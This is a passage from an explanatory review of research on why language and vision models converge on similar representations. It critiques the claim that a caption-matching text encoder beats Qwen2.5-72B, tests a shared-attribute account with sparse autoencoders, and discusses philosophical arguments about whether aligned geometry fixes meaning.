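| Match altered copies of one text | 0.132 | 0.088 |
| Predict the next token | 0.122 | 0.111 |
| Predict the next token, captions of one image joined in pairs | 0.132 | – |

The table helps explain why the small encoder scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B (0.184 to 0.154). Next-token prediction on the same web texts reached only 0.111, so the texts alone don't explain the difference. It also didn't improve much when given two captions of the same image together.

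The researchers also measured how much of each encoder's embedding depends on the scene rather than the wording, using Flickr images with five captions each. In the 32 leading directions, the scene's share was 0.80 for the encoder trained on different captions, 0.66 for the one trained on altered copies and 0.61 for the one trained on next-token prediction. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the first encoder's training directly rewarded it for ignoring differences in wording.

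A comparison on video clips changed the pairs for both the image and text encoders, and most of the gain in score came from changing the text pairs. The score was 0.039 with altered copies of single captions and crops of single frames. It rose to 0.043 when the image encoder compared different frames of a clip, to 0.059 when the text encoder compared different captions, and to 0.067 with both changes.

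The claim that good pairs need 42 times fewer samples is less secure. The encoder trained on different texts about the same image scored 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, and next-token prediction scored 0.111 after 900 million. But each of the encoder's samples contained three texts, so it used 14 times fewer tokens, not 42. The two runs also used different learning rates and batch sizes. The researchers didn't score the next-token model at earlier stages, so it may have reached 0.109 well before the end of training.

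The 0.184 is the average of three runs. A fourth run, with more weight on keeping the vectors spread out, scored 0.121, below Qwen2.5-72B's score. The average of all four is 0.168. At least 43 of the WIT-1024 captions appeared in the training text, but removing them changed none of the scores the researchers checked by more than 0.002.

Balestriero and LeCun have a stake in the result because LeJEPA is their own method and both list AMI Labs among their affiliations. They call next-token prediction "a remarkably inefficient route" to alignment, but they tuned the training settings only for the encoder that matches different texts.

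The comparison needs replication by another group, ideally with settings tuned for every method. The paper describes an independent audit, but the audit recomputed maps for matching images and text without paired examples, which doesn't test the training comparison. The code is public, and the smaller runs would be a practical place to start. In one of these, a 33-million-parameter encoder trained on the texts of 2.16 million images scored 0.108, against 0.071 for next-token prediction.

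### Whether grouped captions are still text alone

The text encoder never receives an image, but images determine which texts it learns to match. For each Flickr photograph, people wrote five captions while looking at it. In the web collection, the captioner LLaVA wrote two of the three texts for each image. The encoder therefore gets information from images through the grouping of texts by image and through LLaVA's descriptions.

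Further runs with the smaller encoder help to separate these. The table gives scores on WIT-1024.

| Texts of each image | Number of images | Match different texts | Match altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative text and two LLaVA descriptions | 50 million | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Two LLaVA descriptions | 50 million | 0.096 | 0.092 |
| Alternative text and a text-only paraphrase | 2.24 million | 0.060 | 0.055 (alternative text only) |

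Matching different texts had a large effect only when it connected the alternative text with LLaVA's descriptions, possibly because alternative text often names a thing, while LLaVA describes what is visible. An encoder that learns to match a building's name with "a tall white tower beside a river" learns what the building looks like from a model that processed the photograph. Wikipedia captions also tend to name things, so such training would be especially useful on WIT-1024. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

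The encoder takes only text as input, but images supplied much of what it learned. Without the captioner, it scored far below large language models. Ordinary language models such as Qwen2.5-72B are still better evidence of what text can teach, even though they score lower than the encoder does with the captioner, because nobody has grouped their training texts by image.

### Objects and their attributes

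Bangachev and colleagues propose that models align because they encode the same attributes of things. Their account builds on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model's vector for an item is roughly a sum of vectors for its attributes. The vector for the Golden Gate Bridge might combine directions for "tourist attraction" and "transport". They write it as

$$f(X)=A\,(Z\odot M)+\eta.$$

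$Z$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which attributes item $X$ has, and it is the same for every model. $M$ lists the strength of each attribute, and $\odot$ multiplies $Z$ and $M$ entry by entry. The matrix $A$ holds the model's direction for each attribute, and $\eta$ is noise. Strengths, directions and noise differ between models.

If the directions are nearly at right angles and there is little noise, the similarity of two items depends mainly on the attributes they share. Two models can then both place a bridge closer to a tunnel than to a chapel, even if "transport" has a different strength in each. This would explain why Gröger and colleagues found that models share neighbours more than exact distances.

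To test the account, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each of 30 sets of COCO vectors from 24 models. They then measured how well the models agreed on neighbours before and after replacing each vector with its few active features. Agreement usually rose, particularly between models of different kinds, and the few exceptions were mostly pairs of the same kind. MAE's original vectors aligned poorly with those of other models, but the replacement removed most of this disadvantage.

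The result is consistent with shared attributes, but the processing could also have raised agreement in other ways. The researchers discarded features that were active on more than 10% of items, which removes much of what all the vectors have in common. Simply subtracting the average vector also raised agreement for every pair of models. Repeating the test with equally sparse features built from random directions would show whether the learned attributes matter.

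Another test matched each feature in one model with a feature in another and checked whether the two were active on the same items. Their activity overlapped far more than it did after the items were shuffled. This is more direct evidence of a correspondence, although statistical significance doesn't measure how much of the structure the models share.

The account also predicts more noise for things that rarely appear in a model's training data. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words of varying frequency. Agreement fell for rarer words, with the drop roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is a word's frequency. The error of an average usually depends on the number of samples in the same way. The pattern remained when they used only single-token words or a single part of speech. But the test involved no vision models, so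 it doesn't show that captions about rare things align less well with pictures.

Shared attributes and co-occurrence could both be part of the explanation. Forks and plates may occur together because they share an attribute, being used at meals, and a model could learn the attribute from the co-occurrence. The attribute account also has the problem with captions, because it treats $Z$ as the same for a photograph and its caption, even though the caption "Town hall" leaves out the attribute "brick".

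### Whether matching geometry fixes meaning

None of these explanations settles what a model's vectors are about. Huh and colleagues suggest that language models could gain "some notion of grounding in the visual domain" without paired images and text. Grounding is the link between words and what they refer to. They compare this to a question William Molyneux asked in 1688, whether a person born blind who gained sight could recognize shapes by vision alone. Their argument implies that the person couldn't at first but would learn quickly, and they cite a study of children who gained sight and followed this pattern.

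Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that alignment can't establish what models represent. They draw on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about the mind. Suppose something inside a model becomes active for dogs, and sometimes for horses in poor light. It might represent dogs, in which case its response to the horses is an error, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse", in which case there is no error. Correlation alone can't show which it represents. A second model with the same pattern would align perfectly with the first, but this wouldn't show what either model represents.

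Landau and Keren look for an answer in theories that tie meaning to function. On these theories, an internal state represents dogs if its role is to help the system deal successfully with dogs. Older versions derive that role from evolution, which would exclude language models, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows it to come from learning as well. Researchers would then need to find out how later parts of a model use a state and whether this helps the model succeed. The experiment that disabled neurons in GPT-J and changed its captions comes closer to testing this than a similarity score does.

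They also cite Gröger and colleagues as evidence that much of the reported alignment was spurious. That claim is too strong for the main result, since the trend in mutual k-NN hardly changed after calibration.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026) argue in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that a vector has meaning only through its relations to other vectors, and that the structure shared by text, images and other data can help explain how symbols get their meaning.

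The table of forks and plates shows a difficulty for this view. Fork and plate have the same probability and the same relation to tyres, so swapping their vectors would leave every similarity unchanged, and nothing in the geometry determines which vector belongs to the fork. Real collections are usually less symmetrical, which is why researchers could match ten categories of pictures and words without any paired examples. If real forks cause the vision model's fork vector, one might say that a matching word vector refers to forks too. But Fodor's problem then arises again for the vision model, because something still has to determine what its vector represents.

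Ramidi and Scharp agree with Landau and Keren that alignment doesn't show that models have found the fundamental structure of reality. They give the example of dragons, which don't exist. The word "dragon" is still close to "serpent" and "monster" in English and in Portuguese, and pictures of dragons are close to pictures of serpents and monsters. Ramidi and Scharp argue that the framework of Huh and colleagues can't describe this case.

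However, Huh and colleagues allow an "event" to be anything that links observations, with no further physical meaning. A story about a dragon and an illustration of it could count as observations of one event, so the mathematics can include them. The shared structure would then reflect what people draw and write about, including things that don't exist.
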